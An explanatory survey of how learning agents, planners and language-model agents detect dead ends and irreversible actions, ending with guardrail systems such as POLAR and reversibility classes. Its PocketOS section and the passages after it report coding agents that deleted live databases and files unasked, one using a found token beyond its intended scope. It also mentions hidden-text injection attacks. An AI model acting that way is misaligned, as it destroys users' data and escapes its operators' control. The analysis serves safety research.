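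The longer warning comes partly from greater sensitivity, because the first flags also came earlier, by a similar amount, for patients who survived. With perfect estimates, the worst-case average could not rank patients any better than the probability of failure, *p*. The total reward can only be 0 or −1, so *p* fully determines its distribution, and the worst-case average is −*p*/α, or −1 if *p* is above α. The improvement must therefore come from how the networks learn. A value of −1 also no longer implies a dead end, because with α at 10%, any action with at least a 10% chance of failure gets −1. Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about the treatments.

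### Learning a way back

Another approach is to learn how to recover, and to treat a state as dangerous if recovery from it looks unlikely. In *Leave No Trace* (2017), Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues train one policy for the task and another that returns the agent to its starting position. The reset policy receives a reward for reaching states like the initial one. If its value function predicts that the reset policy would do badly after the next action, the agent abandons the task and resets. This greatly reduced how often a person had to reset the environment. A low prediction does not prove that there is no way back, because the reset policy may not have learned it yet.

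In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) train a network, without any reward, to predict which of two observations from the same run came first. The order is easy to predict for an intact vase and a broken one, because the intact vase always comes first, whereas two positions in a room can occur in either order. The method treats a step as irreversible if the network is confident about the order. In simple test tasks, agents that rejected such steps never failed, even with no reward to learn from.

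The prediction depends on how the agent behaved when it collected the data. If the records contain only a commuter's morning drives, home always comes before the office, and the network will predict that the drive is irreversible. Even a correct prediction shows only whether an action is irreversible, and many irreversible actions are harmless or necessary.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, train a recovery policy to avoid failure rather than return to the start. They train it on recorded data, with a penalty of 1 for each failure, along with a safety critic that estimates the discounted risk of failure if the recovery policy takes over after an action. A separate task policy proposes actions, and if the critic rates one as too risky, the agent takes the recovery policy's action instead.

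An earlier method, Recovery RL, rates an action by how safe it would be if the agent then continued with its task policy. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a learner driver who leaves the road several times and concludes that narrow roads are too dangerous. The same roads may be safe if an expert is ready to take over. Rating an action by how safe it would be if the safest policy took over leaves the agent more freedom to explore.

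The researchers tested three simulated robots that had to reach a target while avoiding unsafe areas. Any violation ended the episode.

| Method | Point robot: violations in training | Reward | Car: violations in training | Reward | Four-legged robot: violations in training | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 12,375 | 12.6 | 14,850 | 16.7 | 31,450 | 17.0 |
| Recovery RL | 408 | 1.2 | 1,006 | 1.8 | 546 | 7.0 |
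| Zhang and colleagues | 236 | 14.1 | 786 | 15.4 | 706 | 7.0 |

After training, Zhang and colleagues' agents still had violations in 3.5%, 9.1% and 4.8% of test episodes. Their proof that the agent will never enter a dead end assumes that each action has one outcome, every dead end leads to failure within *H* steps, and the critic's estimates are correct. Under the best recovery policy, the discounted risk is 0 in a safe state and at least γ^(*H*−1) in a dead end. With *H* = 10 and γ = 0.9, this minimum is about 0.39, so a threshold between 0 and 0.39 separates safe states from dead ends, but a learned critic may place states on the wrong side of it.

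The violation counts in the table also exclude violations in the recorded data. The training set contained two million steps, half from an agent learning without safety constraints and half from random actions. The random half was necessary because the learning agent's failures were too similar. So the method reduced failures in the final training phase by using failures from an earlier phase.

### What a shield needs to know

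A shield blocks actions judged to lead to unsafe states. Zhang and colleagues' critic does this with learned estimates, while Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield from a formal safety rule and an abstract model of the environment. The computation resembles the elimination algorithm for uncertain outcomes:

1. Mark every state that violates the safety rule.
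2. Mark any other state in which every action might lead to a marked state. Repeat until there is nothing new to mark.
3. While the agent learns or acts, block only the actions that might lead to a marked state.

If the agent starts in an unmarked state, it always has at least one permitted action. The guarantee holds during training too, so the agent does not have to fail in order to learn what is unsafe.

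The model can omit anything that does not affect safety. For the truck with limited fuel, it must include the fuel level, the roads and the cities still to visit. It can leave out how long each road takes, and the agent can learn the fastest route by trial and error. If the safety rule forbids states with too little fuel for the remaining cities, the shield blocks the drive from D back to A. But if the model omits a possible outcome, such as a leak in the tank, the shield may permit an action that strands the truck.

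Killian and colleagues object that such methods assume someone can specify the unsafe states in advance. That assumption is reasonable for a fuel tank, but nobody can list the combinations of measurements that make a patient's death unavoidable.

### Detectors trained on planning tasks

If a planning task is small enough, a program can determine exactly which states are dead ends, which avoids the main difficulty of the sepsis study. Ståhlberg, Francès and Seipp used this to learn one detector for a whole domain in *Learning Generalized Unsolvability Heuristics for Classical Planning* (2021). They explored small tasks completely, labelled every state, and looked for a logical formula that separates the dead ends from the rest. The formulas can compare numbers of objects, such as loose nuts and remaining spanners.

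The learning methods tested include T-SAFE, which accepts only formulas that raise no false alarms on the training states, and a decision tree, which may make some errors. The table shows precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and recall (the share of dead ends detected) on tasks outside the training set. It also shows the recall of *h*², which never raises a false alarm, for comparison.

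| Domain | T-SAFE precision | T-SAFE recall | Tree precision | Tree recall | *h*² recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | 97% | 36% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Childsnack | 100% | 100% | 91% | 98% | 94% |
| Hiking | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nomystery | 87% | 12% | 65% | 92% | 91% |
| Spanner | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| Woodworking | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

The clearest success is in the Spanner domain, where an agent walks down a one-way corridor, collecting single-use spanners, and has to tighten nuts at the far end. The learned formula flags a state as a dead end if there are more loose nuts than usable spanners that the agent carries or can still reach. Ståhlberg and colleagues note that this rule is provably exact for the whole domain, so it also works for corridors far longer than those in the training tasks. Like the truck's fuel rule, it uses counting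 to solve a problem that *h*ᵐ handles poorly, with even *h*³ finding only 31% of the dead ends.

In Nomystery, a delivery domain with limited fuel, the results were much worse. The researchers left out statements that relate three objects, such as the fuel needed to drive between two places, so the formulas could not refer to them. T-SAFE still found rules that raised no false alarms on the training states, but 13% of its alarms on the test states were false.

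The study does not establish how well the detectors work on larger tasks, except where a formula can be checked by proof. The test tasks also had to be small because the researchers needed to label their states. A rule that happens to fit every small task could fail on tasks with more trucks or roads.

A planner can reduce the harm from false alarms by postponing flagged states instead of discarding them. Musayev's *Combining Policies and Heuristics for Classical Planning* describes a search that follows a learned policy until the policy has no good step. The search then takes another state from a queue that puts states predicted to be solvable first and sorts each group by FF's distance estimate. In one example, a flagged state with an estimate of 7 comes after unflagged states with estimates of 8 and 10. If the alarm was false, the planner loses time but can still find the plan.

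### Neural players in Sokoban

*What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* measured how often neural Sokoban players entered dead ends while searching. The players learned from about 500,000 solutions. All used the same network to estimate the distance to the goal, but some considered one move at a time and others proposed positions several moves ahead.

| Search method | Share of dead ends in the search |
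|---|---|
| Monte Carlo tree search, single moves | 22.0% |
| Best-first search, single moves | 18.5% |
| A*, single moves | 13.7% |
| Subgoals four moves ahead | 12.7% |
| Subgoals eight moves ahead | 10.0% |
| Subgoals at varying distances | 8.9% |

The solutions contained no dead ends, so training on them did not teach the distance network to give dead ends poor scores. The networks that propose moves or subgoals have an indirect advantage because they learn to imitate solutions, which never include fatal pushes. According to the paper, subgoal methods enter fewer dead ends partly because they rely less on the distance estimate. This makes the players more likely to avoid dead ends, but they still cannot recognise one after entering it.

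Subgoal methods kept their lead on unfamiliar layouts and much harder puzzles. However, a version that set subgoals twice as far ahead failed on the unfamiliar layouts, probably because it proposed positions the player could not reach.

More recent systems still rely largely on symbolic programs to judge solvability. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) generates Sokoban levels, removes those with simple deadlocks such as a box in a corner, and keeps only levels that an exhaustive solver can complete. The information stored with each level helps check for illegal moves and a correct final position, but these checks would not reveal which push made a level unsolvable. *PACE* (2026) uses Sokoban to test agents that decide how many moves to commit to at once, and also selects its levels with a solver that detects deadlocks. Committing to a long sequence saves decisions, but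 one wrong push in it can make the level unsolvable.

The agent in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) writes its own rules for the game as it learns. One rule is never to trap a box between walls or other boxes. This would help the agent avoid getting boxes stuck in corners, but as a dead-end detector the rule is neither sound nor complete. It would forbid pushing a box onto a goal in a corner, and it would miss a box that can still slide along a wall but has no goal along that wall.

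### Too few failures to learn from

If one action in 10,000 leads to a dead end, an agent has to take about 30,000 actions for a 95% chance of encountering one. A single example is then little evidence of which features of the situation were responsible. Researchers often compensate by showing the detector failures more frequently during training. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues added two final steps before a death to every batch of 62 ordinary steps, but this repeated the same 1,509 deaths without adding new ones.

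The rarity of dead ends also makes test results misleading. In the Nomystery test, half the states were dead ends and 65% of the decision tree's alarms were correct, which implies that it flagged about half of the solvable states. If only one state in 20 were a dead end, a detector with the same error rates would be correct in about 9% of its alarms.

Collecting more examples of dead ends is acceptable in a puzzle or a simulator, where the agent can start again. Elsewhere, each new example may destroy a machine or kill someone, so researchers depend on records of past failures. The theoretical guarantees for exploration remove the need for such failures only with further assumptions or a mentor, and proved nogoods do so only with a model.

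Using a detector also changes the data that the agent collects. If the agent obeys every alarm, it never finds out what would happen if it ignored one, so it cannot correct false alarms from its own experience. It discovers the dead ends that the detector misses only by entering them.

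## Do language-model agents notice what they cannot undo?

A language-model agent usually has no separate dead-end detector. It reads its instructions and the results of its earlier actions, then chooses its next action. It avoids an irreversible action only if the model identifies the action as irreversible or if other software blocks it. In April 2026, neither happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses.

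### The PocketOS deletion

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes an incident at the company a day earlier, on Friday 24 April. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When it found that some login details did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting provider Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

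The agent needed an access token to do this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete storage. The agent used it to send a single command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. The command took nine seconds to delete the volume, which held PocketOS's live database.

According to Crane, Railway kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so the command deleted them too, and the latest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says instead that the command set off further deletions that made the backups look unavailable. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not customers have set up their own.

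PocketOS restored the three-month-old copy and spent Saturday rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data, but it did so soon afterwards. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's post of 27 April announcing the recovery, and Abdelwahab confirms that the customer has all its data back.

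### The deletion as a planning problem

Suppose the goal is a working system with all of PocketOS's current data. There were several possible ways back to it:

| Way back | Who could use it | After the command |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the deletion within 48 hours | PocketOS | unavailable, because only deletions through Railway's dashboard had this delay |
| Restore a recent backup of the volume | PocketOS | closed by the same command |
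| Restore the three-month-old copy | PocketOS | open, but three months of data would be missing |
| Rebuild bookings from other records | PocketOS | open, but slow and incomplete |
| Restore from Railway's offsite backups | Railway's staff | open |

Whether the resulting state was a dead end depends on whose actions we include. PocketOS and its agent had no sequence of actions that would restore all the data, but Railway's staff did. On Saturday, Crane could not tell whether Railway could recover it. If the goal also includes giving Saturday's customers their cars without trouble, the state was a dead end even with Railway's actions included, because the recovery came too late for them.

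The most important fact the agent lacked was that the volume belonged to the live system. Crane quotes an explanation the agent wrote afterwards, which says that it guessed the deletion would affect only staging and did not check. A model's later explanation may not describe what led to the action, but this one fits the task the agent was working on.

In the terms used earlier for model errors, the agent's model of the system contained a false transition, to a state with the live database intact, and lacked the real one. Even a perfect dead-end detector would have raised no alarm if it had used that model. The model also omitted that the same command would remove access to the backups and that the API had no 48-hour delay, both of which made the mistake harder to repair.

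The agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands in git, a program that tracks versions of files, unless the user asked for them. The rule did not cover the deletion, which was not a git command. A rule against all irreversible actions would cover it, but the agent can follow such a rule only if it can tell which actions are irreversible.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. The same command can therefore be undone for two days if someone notices the mistake in time, even if the agent knows no more than before. Crane also called for tokens limited to particular operations and for confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens already existed, but concedes that Railway's design made it too easy to create a token with full access.

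Confusion between real data and a test copy caused further losses that year. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one in July, and that backups saved only part of the data. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Claude Code deleted about 48,000 project files in September because it misread a link between folders, although it had been told to change only a test copy. In November, Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes, which survived because Dropbox kept older versions that the agent could not reach.

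### Unsolvable tasks and Sokoban

These incidents do not show how often agents fail to notice that an action is irreversible, because nobody counts the times they stop before taking one. Controlled tests can measure this, but few do so directly.

One test is to give a model a task that has no solution. In 2024, Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Subbarao Kambhampati gave OpenAI's o1-preview 100 block-stacking tasks to which they had added an impossible goal. The model identified 27 as unsolvable, returned an empty plan for 19 and wrote full but invalid plans for the other 54. The model is now two years old, so its score is weak evidence about current models. The test also doesn't measure whether a model can recognise a dead end during a task, because the contradiction is in the goal from the start.

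Ordinary Sokoban puzzles contain many dead ends. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which o1-preview solved only 10–12% of the Sokoban puzzles alone and about 43% with an external planning program. These figures do not show how many failures were deadlocks rather than illegal moves or unfinished solutions.

*SokoBench* itself uses much simpler puzzles. Each is a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box between them. The player can push the box only towards the goal, and the wall stops it there, so no reachable position is a dead end. The corridors are 5 to 100 squares long, and a model has to write out the whole solution without seeing the effect of any move.

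Monti and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B, all released in 2025. Performance fell consistently once a solution needed more than 25 moves, and access to planning tools helped only modestly. They suggest that the models sometimes lose count, and that a small risk of error at each move adds up. With a 1% risk per move, a model would solve 78% of 25-move problems but only 37% of 100-move problems.

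The scoring also requires the exact shortest solution, so an answer with one extra push fails, although in the game that push would only press the box against the wall. *SokoBench* therefore measures whether a model can keep track of a long, simple sequence. A test of whether it notices dead ends would need puzzles in which a solver had labelled every position as solvable or deadlocked, and would count how often the model pushed a box from a solvable position into a deadlock.

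### Can agents restore an earlier state?

Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, test what happens after a mistake. They study computer-use agents, which look at screenshots and operate ordinary programs with a mouse and keyboard. Their test works as follows:

1. Record an agent completing a task, and keep the recording only if replaying the same actions succeeds three times in a row.
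2. Return to a point partway through the recording and instruct the agent to go off course, usually for one step in the short version of the test and for up to five in the long one. Keep only cases in which the task is now incomplete.
3. Let the agent continue for a limited number of steps.
4. Replay the rest of the original actions. The recovery counts as successful if they complete the task and the restored screen matched the original.

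Two states can look identical on the screen but differ elsewhere, for example in a hidden settings file. The replay can reveal such differences when they affect the rest of the task.

The table shows how often agents returned to the earlier state without being told to, in the short version on the Linux benchmark OSWorld. It also shows their success on whole tasks with and without a recovery procedure, in which a separate model watches for errors and triggers an attempt to go back.

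| Model | Unprompted recovery, up to 2 steps | Unprompted recovery, up to 10 steps | Tasks completed without recovery procedure | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 6.4% | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 5.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 5.3% | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% | 17.3% | 15.7% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 1.4% | 54.9% | 51.6% |

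When Bang and colleagues told the agents to go back and showed them the target screen, recovery rates across the Linux and Windows tests rose by an average of about 18 percentage points. The general-purpose models gained more than EvoCUA and UI-TARS, which have extra training on computer tasks. Bang and colleagues suggest that training on recordings that only move forwards may weaken the ability to go back. They conclude that current agents have some ability to recover but rarely use it unless told to.

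The low unprompted rates may understate how often the agents noticed their mistakes. An agent that corrects an error and then continues the task has left the target state by the time the test checks it, so the test may count this as a failed recovery. This could explain why three of the five models did much worse with ten steps than with two. The method also does not establish that every mistake can be undone with a mouse and keyboard, so the highest possible score is unknown.

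The effects on whole tasks are small. Each figure is an average of two runs, and the differences are at most about the size of the variation between runs. Trying to go back can also make things worse. In one example, the agent restored the wrong screen and then continued as if a font menu were still open.

Returning to exactly the right state seems to help. For tasks that EvoCUA had failed, Bang and colleagues used replay to return it to an earlier point and let it try again. It succeeded more often this way than when it started over, especially if it had only one or two attempts.

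### Checkpoints and compensating actions

Other software can undo steps for the agent. One method is to save a copy of the state, called a checkpoint, and restore it after a failure. Another is to prepare a compensating action for each step, such as a refund for a payment. Database researchers developed the second method in the 1980s for long transactions and called it "sagas".

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that apply these methods to language-model agents. SagaLLM writes the compensating actions when it sets up a workflow and runs them in reverse order if a step fails. STRATUS, which repairs cloud services, saves a checkpoint for each group of changes and uses a separate agent to reverse the changes when a severity measure indicates that it should.

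A checkpoint restores only what it contains. If an agent makes a payment and then returns to an earlier checkpoint, the money is still gone, but the agent no longer has a record of the payment and may pay again. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) cites a system called ACRFence that addresses this by recording irreversible effects and restricting what the agent may repeat after a restore.

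### Searching for an undo path before each call

POLAR, the system that Kang and colleagues developed, looks for a way back before the agent acts. For each tool that can change something, a person writes down how its effects can be reversed. There are five kinds of relation, and each gives a score between 0 and 1:

| What the person writes down | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses this one | *w* |
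| The action is reversible while a stated condition holds | *w* if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for this one at some loss | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| The action permanently uses something up | 0 |
| The action has an effect outside the system | 0 |

Here *w* is the person's confidence in the relation. When the agent proposes an action, POLAR searches these relations for a sequence that would undo it, and gives the sequence the score of its weakest step. POLAR blocks the action if it finds no sequence or if the score is below 0.80. For example, a compensating action with a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 10% scores 0.81, just above the threshold.

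This resembles the search for undo plans in classical planning, but POLAR checks conditions in the current state and does not simulate the full state after the action. The sequence it finds may therefore fail when the agent needs it.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. They ran each of six models 150 times in each domain, with and without POLAR. The table shows the average reward for the airline tasks without POLAR, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much POLAR changed the reward in each domain:

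| Model | Airline reward without POLAR | Change, airline | Change, retail | Change, telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 9B | 0.28 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | +0.18 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.37 | +0.11 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.53 | −0.07 | −0.24 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.66 | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.06 |

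POLAR raised the reward in 8 of the 18 combinations. It helped the four weaker models with airline tasks and often hurt the two stronger ones. In retail, it most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers may legitimately have asked for.

Reward measures whether the agent completed the task, so it cannot show how much harm POLAR prevented. If a customer is entitled to a refund, an agent that refunds the wrong order and an agent that does nothing both fail the task, although only the first has caused a loss. If the correct outcome is to leave a booking unchanged, an agent can succeed simply because POLAR blocks every change. Kang and colleagues did not label the blocked actions as harmful or harmless, so the number of blocks cannot show how much harm POLAR prevented either.

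One experiment suggests that much of POLAR's benefit may come from refusing to act. It limited POLAR to exact inverses, but the system's airline relations contain none, so POLAR blocked nearly every change. The reward for Qwen3-8B still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of experiments. That difference is too small to show whether searching for undo paths works better or worse than refusing almost every change.

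The result also depends on what the person wrote down. If someone had listed "restore from backup" as the inverse of deleting a Railway volume, POLAR could have approved the PocketOS deletion, because that relation omits the fact that the deletion would also remove the backups.

### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi's system, Reversibility Classes, also relies on written judgements, but it sorts actions into five levels and suggests how much freedom an agent should have at each:

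| Class | What it takes to recover | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | nothing, because the action changes nothing | act freely |
| R1 | the agent can restore the earlier state exactly | act, then notify |
| R2 | a further action gives an acceptable result at a limited, known cost | ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3 | a person or an outside process must help, or the effort has no known limit | ask every time |
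| R4 | recovery is impossible | never act without explicit approval |

An action belongs in R1 only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent already has the authority to restore that state, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. By these definitions, deleting a Railway volume through the dashboard could be R1 or R2 for the first 48 hours, while the old API command was at least R3 because only Railway's staff could recover the data. The class therefore depends on how the agent deletes something as well as on what it deletes.

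Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 servers that make software available to AI agents. They put 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. The program treats any tool it does not recognise as R4 unless a trusted description from the tool's developer supports a lower class.

To check the labels, Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Of the 148 tools that received a rating, 75 matched their original label, 67 received a higher class and six a lower one. The sample included all 31 tools labelled R1, but the review put only two tools in that class. Some ratings differed because it was unclear whether an outsider might see the change or who could reverse it. The review was not independent, so it does not show which labels were right, but it shows how much a rating can depend on assumptions about these questions.

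Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see where their system would have asked for approval. Some runs contained attacks, which used hidden text to try to make the agent do something its user had not requested. The researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 successful attacks. Their system would have asked for approval before that action in all 29, while a simple rule of asking before every action that writes or changes something would have done so in 18.

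All 11 extra cases involve fetching a web page. The request can send private data to whoever runs the site, so once the agent has read any data, the system treats such requests as R4 unless the destination is on an approved list. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web requests as ordinary reading, the total fell back to 18. The advantage therefore comes from how the system treats possible data leaks and does not show that five levels generally work better than two.

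Across the 1,209 replayed runs without attacks, the extra coverage would have added only nine requests for approval (1,904, compared with 1,895 for the simple rule). But a replay cannot show whether people would have refused the harmful requests or approved everything after the first few.

### When restoring a snapshot destroys work

Even a complete backup may not be safe to restore. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's edit change a text file after they had saved a copy, and in some cases made another edit afterwards, as a colleague might. They then compared three ways of undoing the first edit, using four versions of the file in each situation:

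| Later edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if nothing else has changed | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | original restored | original restored | original restored |
| In a different paragraph | later work erased | stops and leaves the file alone | agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| On the same line | later work erased | stops and leaves the file alone | stops and leaves the file alone |

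In all eight cases with later work, restoring the saved copy erased that work. Classical planning avoids this problem by assuming that only the agent's actions change anything, so an undo plan just has to restore the earlier state. When other people use the same files, the aim is to remove the agent's mistake while keeping everything they have done since, and the resulting state may never have existed before.

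The same thing happened with a database. The agent created a table, and a later edit added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its state before the agent acted, but it also deleted the new row. A test that checked only for the original state would have reported a perfect recovery.
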